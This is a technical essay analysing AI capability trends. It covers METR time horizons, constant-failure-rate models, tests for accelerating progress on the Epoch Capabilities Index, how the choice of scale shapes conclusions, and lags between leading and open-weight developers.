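The logistic curve is a convenient shape and doesn't explain why models fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple mechanism, in which an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured in human time. This is the multiplication behind exact-match scores, with hours in place of tokens. If the failure rate is λ per hour, then

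P(success) = e^(−λt), so h = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

The horizon of h hours is now a half-life, so each further h hours of work halves the chance of success. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If developers cut the failure rate by a constant percentage every year, the horizon grows exponentially even though the underlying improvement does not accelerate.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026) tried this decay curve in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles. They sorted the problems into six groups by human solving time and fitted the curve to each group's average success rate. For the median model, the curve explained 92% of the variation between groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a half-life of 4.07 hours, close to the 4.28-hour horizon from the logistic formula.

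Six data points per model provide only a weak test, and Holmes and Schmitt dropped groups in which a model solved nothing. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life ranged from about 3.8 to 5 hours depending on the number of groups. They also note that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight, after which little can go wrong.

Results on METR's tasks are evidence against a literal reading of the model. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, an AI model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. So a 50% success rate at some length largely means that the AI model reliably solves some tasks of that length and reliably fails others.

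Mixing tasks with different failure rates also changes the curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 2 per hour. Average success is then 52% on one-hour tasks and 18% on ten-hour tasks. A single failure rate with the same 50% horizon would give only about 0.2% at ten hours. A constant failure rate may therefore fit each kind of task well but not their average.

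### Reading off 80% or 99%

Half the attempts failing is too many for most work, so people often quote the horizon at 80%. Under the logistic formula, the horizons at stricter thresholds are

h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/α) and h₉₉ = h × 99^(−1/α)

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. These horizons imply an α of about 0.8. The table extends that curve and compares it with the curve for a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon.

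| GPT-5 | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Success on a task of 10 × the 50% horizon | 13% | 0.1% |

The 99% figures differ fourfold and come almost entirely from the assumed curve. Testing one directly would take hundreds of attempts at short tasks.

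If α is the same for every model, a stricter success threshold divides all horizons by the same number. On a log-hours scale, the 80% line runs parallel to the 50% line, about 2.5 doublings lower. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, models would reach a given task length at 80% about ten and a half months after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% almost three years after. On a scale of hours, the gap between the lines keeps widening even though the delay stays the same.

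In METR's fits, the slope α differs between models, so the 50% and 80% horizons can grow by different amounts. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose 2.5-fold and the 80% horizon only about 1.4-fold. Fitting a separate slope for each model also means that better results can lower a model's horizon. If all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to passes, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve gets steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures.

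Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons on real work are far below those that people extrapolate from benchmarks. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work and 41 times Google's. If the factor of 33 were constant, real work would lag by five doublings, or about a year and a half at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026, which would mean a shallower slope on a log scale as well as a delay. The comparison combines a stricter threshold, messier work and an extrapolation from ECI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

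### Growth faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. This is hard to see on a plot of hours, because exponential growth already curves upward there. On a plot of log-hours, exponential growth is a straight line and anything faster curves upward.

Under the constant-failure-rate model, steady work could produce such growth. The table compares a failure rate that falls by 0.1 per hour every year with one that halves every year.

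| Year | Rate falling by 0.1 | Horizon | Rate halving | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 hours | 0.5 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours | 0.25 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.3 hours | 0.125 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours | 0.063 | 11 hours |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 0.031 | 22 hours |
| 6 | 0 | No limit | 0.016 | 44 hours |

If the failure rate falls each year by a fifth of its starting value, the horizon grows by 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in successive years and then becomes infinite. The horizon also becomes infinite in a finite time if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 200 days, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 days.

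An agent with finite ability could have an infinite horizon if its chance of success stopped falling as tasks of the same kind got longer, perhaps because it noticed and repaired all of its mistakes. This might not extend to tasks that take people years, since those may need skills that none of METR's tasks require.

Measured doubling times have been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's figures are 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. These periods overlap, and a single switch from one exponential to a faster one would produce the same pattern as a continual speed-up. However, only a continual speed-up leads to an infinite horizon.

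Forecasters who extended the long-run exponential trend have guessed too low, but growth has also fallen well short of at least one faster curve. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her own median forecast to 24 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour in February 2026.

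### A predicted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper subtitled *A Competing Hypothesis*. They argue that AI progress consists of separate technologies that each take off and then level off. Their model multiplies two of them:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning training (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the main version, b and r are both sigmoids. The fitted curve for base ability reaches its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

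That forecast depends on the link function, which here is the assumed curve from release date to ability. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials for b and r, which make the horizon grow forever, and splines, flexible curves made of joined pieces. They preferred the sigmoids partly because their errors were smaller. Converted to minutes, the typical errors were 14 for the sigmoids, 23 for the splines and 54 for the exponentials. The error was 18 minutes for METR's simple exponential and 5 for a single sigmoid fitted directly to the horizons.

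These errors are measured in minutes of horizon, so the latest models dominate them. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold gives a squared error of about 11 square minutes, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% gives about 300. In log-hours, the GPT-2 error would be far larger. Setting γ₂ to zero turns the version with the 54-minute error into METR's exponential curve, which fits much better, so the gap comes from how the researchers fitted the models, not from an inability of exponentials to fit the data. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

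The scale also affects what an inflection point means. Growth in a sigmoid measured in hours speeds up until the halfway point and then slows down, whereas growth in its logarithm slows from the start and is at half its initial rate by the halfway point. When sigmoids are multiplied, their logarithms add, so growth in the logarithm of the product also slows throughout. A pure product of sigmoids therefore can't produce the shrinking doubling times that METR found. The fitted model can for a while, because the "1 +" makes the effect of reasoning negligible at first and lets it grow rapidly later.

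The single sigmoid's forecast soon failed. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, when the best time horizons were a little under two hours. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted curve had a limit of just under four hours, compared with about twelve for Opus 4.6.

The two-part model should be tested at a later date because it predicted that growth would continue until mid-2026. Extending METR's 196-day trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in early July 2026. In the model, reasoning is about halfway up its curve by then, so the plateau should be at roughly 13 hours or less. Adjusting for METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, would raise that limit to about 20 hours.

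METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week and puts the doubling time at around 3.6 months. A working week of forty hours is at least twice the plateau estimated above, so horizons on tasks with checkable answers did not level off when predicted. The evidence is less favourable for tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

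Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative if there was no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. They could argue that such a breakthrough has since arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic in which METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. But if forecasters can add another sigmoid whenever growth continues, the model can fit any trend. To make it testable, they would have to say beforehand how many technologies there are and when the last one will level off.

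## Testing whether AI progress has accelerated since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons grew about 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI found both changes by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to each series.

The ECI analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. Of the 5,000 break dates tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The second slope is 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends just before the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the two fitted lines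 have to meet, and the steeper one must therefore start before a sudden jump in scores.

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The broken line scored better by 5.2 points, or odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour. But with only 17 data points, the standard small-sample correction reduces the difference to 1.6 points and the odds to about 2 to 1. The ECI records up to the end of 2025 are therefore only weak evidence of a break.

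The size of the speed-up also depends on where the series starts. Each rate in the table is the gain in Epoch AI's score between two models, divided by the time between them. The earlier period ends with GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), and the later one runs from there to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

| First model | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
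| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 12 |

Progress speeds up from every starting point, but the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one ranges from 1.7 to 12. The record rose by less than one point between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, so starting with GPT-4 compares the later period with a lull. Starting earlier avoids this but relies on poorly measured models such as Gopher, whose score of 104 has an interval from 82 to 110.

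### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more thorough test using four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

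| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Broken line | Straight, with a break if the data justify one | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises |
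| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Each curve was judged by how well it predicted later models. For ECI, each curve was first fitted to models released up to June 2024, and its errors were measured on the models that followed. This process was then repeated, adding one more model to the fit each time. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. Other measures covered the next release and periods of three, nine and twelve months.

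The researchers prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release;
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best available score on each day;
- the same daily series, but with straight lines between records instead of steps.

They also removed one model or a tenth of the daily data at a time to see whether a different curve would rank first.

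ECI, log time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the reasoning split predicted best. It estimated a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. But on each measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well. The data therefore support a speed-up but do not show whether progress settled at a new steady rate or is still accelerating, and forecasts for 2028 would differ greatly between the two cases.

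Testing on later models guards well against curves that merely fit the past. It is only a partial safeguard for the reasoning split, because the researchers chose that split after seeing which models did well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The set of curves also favours acceleration, since all five smooth curves can only bend upward. If progress had gradually slowed, the straight line would probably have scored best.

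A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a set-up that developers haven't trained for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

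### What the logarithm does to the test

Steady doubling is a straight line in log-hours, so acceleration in this test means that the doubling time has got shorter. If the test had used hours instead, a horizon that doubled every seven months forever would have counted as acceleration, and the straight line would have been rejected even without data from reasoning models. The log scale therefore makes the test stricter and its positive result more informative.

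The other three measures have a similar scale built in, because they use a logistic curve to convert scores into capability. Agreement among the four therefore doesn't test that choice of scale. Exponentiating every measure would make WeirdML V2 show acceleration too, and a scale that compressed high values enough would remove the acceleration from all four.

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI compares a gain of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models with 14 for reasoning models. The record-setting non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138, and the record-setting reasoning models between 137 and 162. These ranges barely overlap, so the two rates come from different parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented a bit less than half as much improvement as a point below it, both rates would represent the same pace of improvement.

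The initial jump is more robust. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2, a record for non-reasoning models. No monotone transformation can make these scores equal. It would also be a strange coincidence if the value of a point suddenly halved at exactly the level where reasoning models begin, unless something about the benchmarks changed there.

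### A distortion that both series might share

Lewis, who also objects to ECI's link function, argues that the benchmarks did change from 2024 on. Developers released many new ones, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In ECI's fit, these newer benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as steeply as the older ones.

A change in the skills that benchmarks test can produce a kink in the index. Suppose models improve at constant rates of 6 points a year in general knowledge and 14 in reasoning. If the older benchmarks give knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%, the index rises by 7.6 points a year. If the newer ones reverse those weights, it rises by 12.4 points a year, about 1.6 times as fast, although neither skill has sped up.

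This could happen in ECI because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so old and new models are scored on different mixtures. If every model had been tested on every benchmark, the weights wouldn't shift in this way, though easy benchmarks would still stop separating the best models.

The ECI formula divides by a benchmark's slope when it converts scores into points, so steeper benchmarks don't by themselves inflate the index. The penalty on extreme slopes could interfere with this correction. Lewis found that without the penalty, newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as older ones, rather than 1.5 times. If the higher figure is right, the published index divides recent gains by too small a number and overstates them by about a third. Correcting for this would reduce the 1.85-fold speed-up to roughly 1.4, so the penalty alone could explain a good part of the acceleration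 but not all of it.

Lewis offers a similar explanation for time horizons. About the shortest quarter of the tasks in METR's suite are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. A long task is roughly a chain of short actions, so small gains on each action multiply, as in exact-match scoring. The share of tasks solved starts to rise faster at about 25%, where the short actions run out. On this account, ECI and time horizons agree about 2024 because both switched to steeper, more reasoning-heavy tests as reasoning models arrived.

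### How well the explanation fits

WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, which fits Lewis's account because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join. But this fits Epoch AI's explanation about restricted attempts and tools just as well. The mathematics index also gives Lewis some support, because its only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the rest. Lewis thinks the index's kink may be smaller than ECI's, which would make sense if a smaller change in slope produced it, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

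The same index's acceleration also counts against part of the explanation. The index covers only mathematics, so it can't have drifted from general knowledge to reasoning as ECI may have. Epoch AI also gave each question its own slope and set the penalty so that 95% of slopes fell within a factor of ten of the median, which leaves plenty of room for steep questions.

The timing fits poorly with the time-horizon explanation. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023. If the join is at about 25%, the best models passed it at least a year and a half before the estimated break in October 2024. METR has since changed its tasks, so the join may have been at a different score in the older suite, but this would need checking.

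The distortion may also be too small to explain the apparent acceleration. As the previous section described, counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as passes lowers its horizon by about a quarter, or 0.4 doublings. Between o1-preview in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew from 22 to 289 minutes, or 3.7 doublings. That is about 40% more than the 2.6 doublings expected at the old rate. An error of 0.4 doublings in the latest model's horizon would account for less than half of the 1.1-doubling difference.

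Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates closely match METR's log-horizons (R² = 0.996), but this does not establish that both accelerate by the same amount. A line whose slope rises by 40% halfway along matches a straight line with an R² of 0.993, so the kink in their estimates could be noticeably smaller than the one in METR's.

A few refits could settle much of this. Analysts could re-estimate the ECI trend without the penalty on slopes, and then without the mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks. If the ratio of 1.85 fell close to 1, Lewis would be largely right. For time horizons, they could repeat the search for a break with separate slopes for short actions and longer tasks, or with HCAST alone. METR's original paper included an HCAST-only fit, which gave a steeper trend overall. That agrees with Lewis, but it matters more whether the steeper trend still bends in 2024. Running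 GPT-4 and its contemporaries on the newer benchmarks would help most with ECI, because old and new models would then be scored on the same mix of benchmarks.

Until someone does this, the best reading seems to be that progress really has sped up, though by an uncertain amount. Newer benchmarks put more weight on reasoning, which probably exaggerates the speed-up in general capability. This is much less of a problem for measuring progress in mathematics and programming, because those are the skills the newer benchmarks test.

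### Release dates and records

Developers' release schedules can also change the slope of a progress curve. Suppose capability inside the companies rises by a steady 8 points a year, but over one year the delay between finishing a model and releasing it shrinks from nine months to three. The models released at the end of that year are 18 months more advanced than those released at the start, so the public curve rises by 12 points. Progress appears 50% faster for a year and then returns to normal. Shrinking delays can't sustain a higher rate for long, because a delay can't fall below zero.

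Frequent releases inflate records in another way, because a record goes to whichever model had the luckiest measurement. If ten equally capable models have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. With two models, it will be about 1 point too high. Moving from two such releases a year to ten would therefore give the record a one-time increase of about 2 points.

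Neither effect is big enough to explain a doubled rate over two years. The daily series in Epoch AI's study also keep periods with many model releases from getting extra weight, though they can't correct for shorter delays or records set by luck.

A curve of industry records can also hide differences between developers. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 break in the ECI trend came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025. Each company's rate roughly doubled once, rather than the frontier's rate doubling twice.

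Public scores show Anthropic's models improving faster since September 2025. In Epoch AI's September data, they gained about 12 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Ending the second period with Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks before Fable 5, lowers its rate to about 16 points a year, so the speed-up is modest or large depending on which model comes last.

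### Claude Mythos Preview

The same sensitivity affected the first claims about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its own version of ECI. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier record-setting models, which rose by 13.6 points a year. That put it about five months ahead of the trend.

Turning this lead into a speed-up requires a starting date. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before, Anthropic's estimate of the slope jumped from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. A rate based on two months says little about a trend, however. For a model that is d points above a line of slope b, the apparent speed-up over the previous T years is

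1 + d / (bT)

With d = 5.8 and b = 13.6, the same score gives a speed-up of 3.6 over two months, 1.9 over six months and 1.4 over a year.

Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. If Mythos had marked a faster trend for all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have been higher. At that point, Mythos looked more like a one-off jump from a new and stronger family of models.

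The choice of scale affects the size of Mythos's jump above the trend more than whether there is a jump. Mythos scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, when the trend predicted a gain of a little over 2 for that period. To put Mythos back on trend, a scale would have to make those points worth less than a third as much as earlier ones, which is a much sharper change than anyone has proposed.

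Time horizons added little independent evidence. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend at 50% success and on or slightly below trend at 80%. For Mythos, Todd used the correlation between AECI and time horizons to predict about 40 hours at 50% and 6 hours at 80%. The 80% prediction would have been six months of progress in two months. But these predictions can't confirm AECI because they were derived from it, and the 50% prediction exceeded the longest task in METR's suite at the time, which took 30 hours.

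### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More evidence was available by November 2026. The twofold speed-up at Anthropic mentioned earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw results for unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

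Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speedup of about a factor of two (range 1.3 to 3) over the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, for well-specified tasks only. On AECI alone, it reports a ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis adds about as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores.

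When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, making its recent progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The ratio would also fall if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic is getting a boost that OpenAI had already received in 2024. In that case, the 2025 break might reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than AI speeding up research.

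METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Better reasoning training remains a possible cause. The slope of a capability index can't identify the cause of a change, and the evidence that might have identified it has largely been redacted.

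The internal models help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. Mowshowitz says that the data from public models alone could still fit a step at Mythos with the same slope before and after. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the single step a poor fit.

Progress may have both jumped once and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different groups of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, gave 1.69. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached 2 times only recently. These are fits by eye to a few noisy points, but they show that even if progress has accelerated, the size of the acceleration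 is still uncertain.

### The baseline and the scale

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's baseline is a 19-month average that starts at about the time of the 2024 break, so its factor of two is measured against a rate that was already fast for the industry. dprkay puts METR's new trend at 29 AECI points a year. If AECI and ECI points are equivalent, which isn't certain, that would be 3.5 times the industry's rate before April 2024.

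The baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses one to define "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold is met when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it might do so imminently.

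Whether progress meets this threshold depends on the scale. Steady exponential growth would meet it repeatedly if task length is measured in hours, but in log-hours, which are roughly linear in AECI, progress would meet it only if the doubling time halved.

Suppose AECI rose by 15 points a year during the 19-month baseline and by 29 points in the following year. The table compares three assumptions about the value of a point.

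| Value of an AECI point | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 points | 4.9 |
| Stays the same | 1.9 |
| Halves every 20 points | 0.8 |

On the last scale, the acceleration in METR's data appears as a slowdown. There is no particular reason to prefer that scale, but nobody has tested AECI's spacing closely enough to justify treating the factor of two as a fact about capability in general. It is safer to read the factor as describing the odds of success on the kinds of tasks in the index.

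### Two further results in November

METR's next report appeared fifteen days later and used time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported exponential growth for some capabilities, which is steady progress on a log-hours scale. This need not conflict with the finding of a twofold acceleration, because the assessment of Anthropic covers one company and includes its unreleased models. If the industry-wide ratio of 1.4 carried over to log-hours, a doubling time of four months would fall to just under three. Such a change would be hard to detect in the few months since it began, especially with a revised set of tasks.

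The revision also creates a new join between the old tasks and the added ones. If the added tasks discriminate more or less sharply between models than the old ones do, the trend could bend where the best models reach them. The argument about short actions and HCAST would then also apply at the top of the scale.

The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results on judgment support Epoch AI's caution about generalising from mathematics and programming. The tests cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether progress on judgment is also accelerating from a lower level. A time horizon or ECI score wouldn't show this either unless its test suite included more tasks that require judgment.

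The newest ECI record also came in November, when Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September predicted 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, but at the upper edge of the range for a single new model. Under the logistic formula, its 6-point lead over the trend multiplies the odds of success by about 3.5 on ARC-AGI and 1.6 on WeirdML, the two benchmarks whose slopes an earlier section compared.

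The growth rate here also depends on the start date. No model in the September data had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5 from June, so by late August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's fit. The frontier rose at about 27 points a year when measured from June, nearly twice the trend, but at about 17 when measured from the first reasoning models in September 2024. The case for a new acceleration at the frontier is therefore much weaker over the longer period.

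For Fable 5.2 to fall on the old line, points above 162 would have to be worth about half as much as those below. The scale also calls for caution because Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian version of ECI on 4 November, after it had fitted the trend and just before it reported the record. The two versions share their anchor models but may differ at 174, where the treatment of nearly perfect scores can affect the result. Refitting the trend with the new scores for all the earlier models would show how much of the 6-point lead remains.

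## Comparisons that do not depend on the vertical axis

If a developer releases a model in June that scores the same as a rival's model from January, the developer is five months behind the rival on that test. The gap is the same in accuracy, log-odds or ECI points, because a monotone transformation gives both models the same new score and does not change their release dates. A horizontal comparison like this fixes a score and measures the distance between two systems in time, compute or money.

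### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leading developer releases a model every six months, and the models score 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. A follower matches each score six months after the leader.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 30 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 12 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 18 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 1.56 | 6 months |
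| 24 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.65 | 6 months |

In accuracy the follower seems to be catching up, and in log-odds it seems to be falling further behind. In months it does neither.

To see why this always works, let g(t) be the leader's score at date t and h(t) the follower's. Then

lag = t − g⁻¹(h(t))

where g⁻¹ gives the date at which the leader reached a score. A transformation f turns the follower's score into f(h(t)), but finding that height on the leader's transformed curve means undoing f again, so the date stays the same. Whether a lag grows or shrinks is therefore an ordinal fact too. If the follower had needed eight months to match the 95%, the lag would have grown on every scale. A steady lag says nothing about the pace of progress, though. A follower that repeats the leader's path six months late is six months behind whether that path is speeding up or levelling off.

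Real models seldom tie exactly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before the follower's release a leading model first scored at least as high. This rule uses only the order of the scores. In June 2026, it put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### How far behind open-weight models are

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on ECI. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at three months, or 7 points.

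Epoch AI's average lag in months is shorter than the 8-point gap implies. At the frontier's rate of about 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Individual models also suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had led with 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, so closed models passed Kimi's score between those dates, five to eight and a half months before Kimi reached it. Epoch AI presumably matches models differently to get its average, so it is safer to compare that average with Epoch AI's earlier estimate than with anyone else's.

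The lag also varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for spotting mistakes in photos of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4–7 months for cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These differences don't come from the vertical scale, but they mean that open-weight models have no single lag independent of the test.

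An error in the follower's score still shifts the lag by roughly the error divided by the leader's rate of progress. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a 2-point error shifts the lag by less than two months. In the year after GPT-4's release, the ECI record rose by less than a point, so the same error could have shifted a lag by a year or more.

An ECI lag also depends more on the link function than a lag on one benchmark does. Stretching the finished index can't change the lag, but refitting the index with another curve could. Developers and evaluators have run different models on different benchmarks, so a refit could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

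### Ceilings, missing matches and the choice of test

On a saturated test, a follower that reaches the ceiling has matched the first leading model to get there. Nobody can tell from the score whether it has also matched the better models released since.

A lag also can't be measured until the follower has caught up. Suppose the follower matched three of the leader's scores after 3, 4 and 5 months, but still hasn't matched a higher one that the leader reached ten months ago. The completed lags average four months, even though the follower is already at least ten months behind on the highest score. An average that leaves out unfinished lags is too low whenever the lag is growing.

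Test designers also prefer questions on which current models differ. The index that yaroslavvb uses relies on today's hard benchmarks, so models from 2023 all score low, their order is noisy, and a lag measured back to them means little. If designers retire the questions that every good model now answers, they remove from the test the skills on which followers have caught up, which can make the remaining lag look longer.

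### Compute for the same score

Compute-equivalent gain expresses a better training method as a saving in compute. If the old method needs C_old to reach a score and the new one needs C_new, then

gain = C_old / C_new

If a new method uses 10²⁴ operations to reach a score that used to take 4 × 10²⁴, it is four times as efficient at that score. Rescaling the score doesn't change this ratio.

Researchers rarely have two models with equal scores and known compute, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a fitted line instead:

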